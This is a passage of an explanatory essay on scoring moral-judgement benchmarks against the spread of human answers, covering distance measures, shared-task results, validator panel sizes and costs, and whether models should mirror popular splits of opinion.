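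*Scruples* lets readers judge that a story's author was in the wrong, that someone else was, that everybody was, that nobody was, or that more information is needed. The last option lets readers mark a story as unclear without picking a side. It made up 2.1% of the judgements in a sample of 2,500 stories.

A full release of a machine-labelled benchmark would include each item's text and machine label, every vote with a code for the validator, the written reasons, and the step at which the item was dropped. The builder should also report model scores before and after filtering. In the invented benchmark, the model matches 84.8% of all the labels, 94.9% of those that three validators confirmed and 70.9% of those they didn't. Readers could use the released file to check whether the model or the labels were at fault for the lower agreement on unconfirmed items.

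Keeping rejected items carries some risks. Written reasons can reveal who wrote them, so the builder may have to edit or withhold a few. Developers might also train models on the rejected labels by accident, so the builder should mark them clearly in the file.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

Contested items need a score that doesn't assume one correct answer. Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong. One model's answer is "wrong" every time, and another's is "wrong" 62% of the time. The usual measure compares each model's most common answer with the majority's, so both models score 100%. A score based on the label distribution instead uses |q − s|, the gap that Russo and colleagues measured between the share of people who say "wrong" (q) and the share of the model's answers that are "wrong" (s). The gap is 0.40 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

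With more than two possible answers, researchers can add up the differences. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives the formula for this Manhattan distance, where i stands for one of N items and c for one of the possible answers:

MD = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c |s_ic − q_ic|.

When there are two answers, the formula counts every difference twice, so the two models get 0.80 and 0.04. Total variation distance, one of the measures Lourie and colleagues recommend, is half the Manhattan distance and gives 0.40 and 0.02 again. Anyone comparing results from different studies has to check which version each study used.

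Cross-entropy, another common measure, is −Σ_c q_c log s_c for each item. It penalises confident mistakes heavily and is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* notes that cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the human votes. A model that predicts every split perfectly scores 0 on an item with full agreement but 0.67 on one that divides people 60 to 40. Deleting contested items would therefore improve this model's average cross-entropy, even though its predictions were already perfect.

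Distance has a weakness of its own, as the table shows.

| How the model answers | Distance when 60% say "wrong" | Distance when 95% say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" every time | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "Wrong" half the time on every item | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "Wrong" 62% of the time on the first item, 93% on the second | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A model that guesses at random looks good on a test set that contains only contested items. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes this problem and adds a second measure, the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement. A model scores well on this measure only if it is less certain about the items that divide people than about the others, so the test also needs items that people agree on.

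### Results from a shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Learning With Disagreements competition, in which 15 teams predicted how people's answers would be spread. None of its four datasets contains moral verdicts. The organisers scored predictions with Manhattan distance on two datasets and with Wasserstein distance on the two with answers on a numbered scale. Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. Lower scores are better on both measures.

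| Dataset | Measure | Best result | Same common distribution for every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Manhattan, averaged over three labels | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated from −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |

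The systems learned something about disagreement in all four datasets, but not much about irony. For irony, halving the Manhattan figures gives an average distance of 0.21 for the best system and 0.26 for the simple guess. Some of the 0.21 may reflect the small number of votes rather than the system's errors, because a reply typically had only about five annotators. If the true split is 60 to 40, even a system that predicts it exactly will be 0.17 away, on average, from the result of five votes.

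Teams could also predict how each annotator would answer. On irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. On the VariErr sentence pairs, the best system was wrong 12.4% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the same baseline, and the leading systems used the annotators' written reasons. The three best teams overall built their predicted distributions from predictions about individuals. These results are a practical reason to store who cast each vote and why.

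The results may not carry over to moral benchmarks. The subject is different, and every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so a system could learn individual annotators' habits. A language model tested on a moral benchmark usually has no information about the validators.

### How many votes an item needs

If a builder draws n validators at random, the standard error of the estimated share is

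√(p(1 − p)/n).

When the true share is 60%, the standard error of the measured share is 0.28 with three validators, 0.11 with twenty and 0.05 with a hundred. Three validators can produce only four shares (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%), so they can't show a 60–40 split. On average, a model that predicted the true share would be 0.23 from the measured share, and one that always predicted 50% would be 0.26 from it. Their distances from the true share are 0 and 0.10. With twenty validators, the measured distances fall to 0.09 and 0.12, which are still closer together than the true ones.

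Squaring the differences allows a correction. If q̂ is the share in a panel of n validators and s is the model's share, then

(q̂ − s)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1)

equals (q − s)² on average. The second term subtracts the part that comes from chance in the votes. A builder can average this over hundreds of items and get a sound overall figure even with three validators per item. The value for any single item is still unreliable, and can even be negative.

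For other measures, Lourie and colleagues estimate the best score that anyone could achieve. They assume that the true shares for all stories come from one statistical distribution, fit it to the votes, and combine it with each story's own votes to get a range of likely shares. They then calculate how well a predictor that knew the true shares would score. On the Reddit stories, its F1 would be 0.707 rather than a perfect 1, compared with 0.490 for people and 0.305 for the best model of 2020. In simulations with three votes per item, the estimate was off by 1.1% for accuracy and 3.1% for F1.

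Studies disagree on how large a panel should be, partly because they measure different things. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how polarised opinion is become little more reliable beyond 20 annotators per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters are needed to compare models reliably. When the researchers accounted for the habits of individual raters, who each judge many items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, a large budget is better spent on new items than on more votes for the old ones.

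### Spending votes where they matter

Having twenty validators judge every item is expensive. It is cheaper to start with three per item and add twenty new ones only where the first three didn't all confirm the label. The table shows what this would cost for the invented benchmark, using Bowman and Dahl's estimate of 45 seconds per judgement at $15 an hour. That estimate was for simple sentence pairs, so moral scenarios would cost more.

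| Plan for 1,000 items | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three validators for each item | 3,000 | $563 |
| Three for each, then 20 more for the 421 rejected items | 11,420 | $2,141 |
| As above, plus 20 more for 100 retained items | 13,420 | $2,516 |
| Twenty for each item | 20,000 | $3,750 |

Twenty votes per item are enough to sort most rejected items. A clear label (p = 0.95) gets about 19 endorsements, a contested one (p = 0.6) about 12 and a mislabelled one (p = 0.1) about 2. If the builder counts a label as clear when at least 17 of the 20 voters endorse it, fewer than 2% of clear items will be mistaken for contested ones, and vice versa.

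The builder should leave the first three votes out of the new estimate. The item was rejected because of those votes, so including them would make its label look less popular than it is. When a label that 95% of the population endorses is rejected, its support among those three validators averages only about 65%.

This plan never re-examines the 579 items that passed, including the 65 or so contested ones that got three matching votes by chance. The plan in the third row of the table fixes this by drawing 100 of the retained items at random and giving each twenty new validators. About 11 should turn out to be contested. Each sampled item stands for 5.79 retained ones, so the builder would estimate that about 64 of the retained items are contested. Adding the 235 found among the rejected items gives 299, close to the 300 that the benchmark started with.

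The sample check doesn't identify the contested items in the rest of the "agreed" set, and its estimate of 11%, based on 100 items, has a margin of error of about six percentage points. But readers can use it to judge roughly how far to trust the set, and the builder can use it to estimate how the model would have scored on the original mix of items.

### Should a model copy a popular split?

Some people will object that a model shouldn't call eating meat wrong 35% of the time just because 35% of people think so, and they are right when the model is giving advice. Someone who asks twice whether to move her mother into a care home and gets opposite answers is no better off than if she had tossed a coin. Popularity also doesn't make a view acceptable. If 40% of a population approved of torture, a model that matched the population's views would recommend torture in 40% of its answers.

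This is a good reason not to train a model to spread its own verdicts the way a crowd's are spread, but it doesn't justify discarding the votes, because predicting a disagreement, acknowledging it and taking a position are different skills. A builder can test each with a different question.

To test prediction, the builder can ask the model, "Out of 100 adults in this country, how many would call this wrong?" The question has a factual answer, so the model can be scored by how far its number is from the true one. But an answer of 50 is ambiguous. Lourie and colleagues point out that a probability of one half can mean that people are evenly divided, or that they all agree but the model can't predict which side they take. To distinguish these cases, they had their models predict how likely each possible split of opinion was. A builder testing a chatbot could ask for a range as well as a number.

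The wording of an answer shows whether a model acknowledges disagreement. A good answer would mention that people disagree when a user asks for advice about the care home, but not when a user asks about emptying a grandmother's bank account. The score needs to include how often the model mentions disagreement in each kind of case, because a model that adds "opinions differ" to every answer would be right about the first and wrong about the second.

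Researchers shouldn't score a model's position on a contested item by whether it agrees with the majority. They can instead record the verdict and check whether it changes when the question is reworded and whether the stated reason supports it. They should also allow for mixed answers. In *D2VBench*, the two judging models ranked the tested models in the same order when an answer could match several actions, but in different orders when it could match only one.

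Suppose 35% of people call eating meat wrong. A model could estimate that figure exactly, tell the user that people disagree, and still argue every time that eating meat is wrong. Despite its perfect prediction, the distance between its verdicts (100% "wrong") and people's (35% "wrong") would be 0.65.
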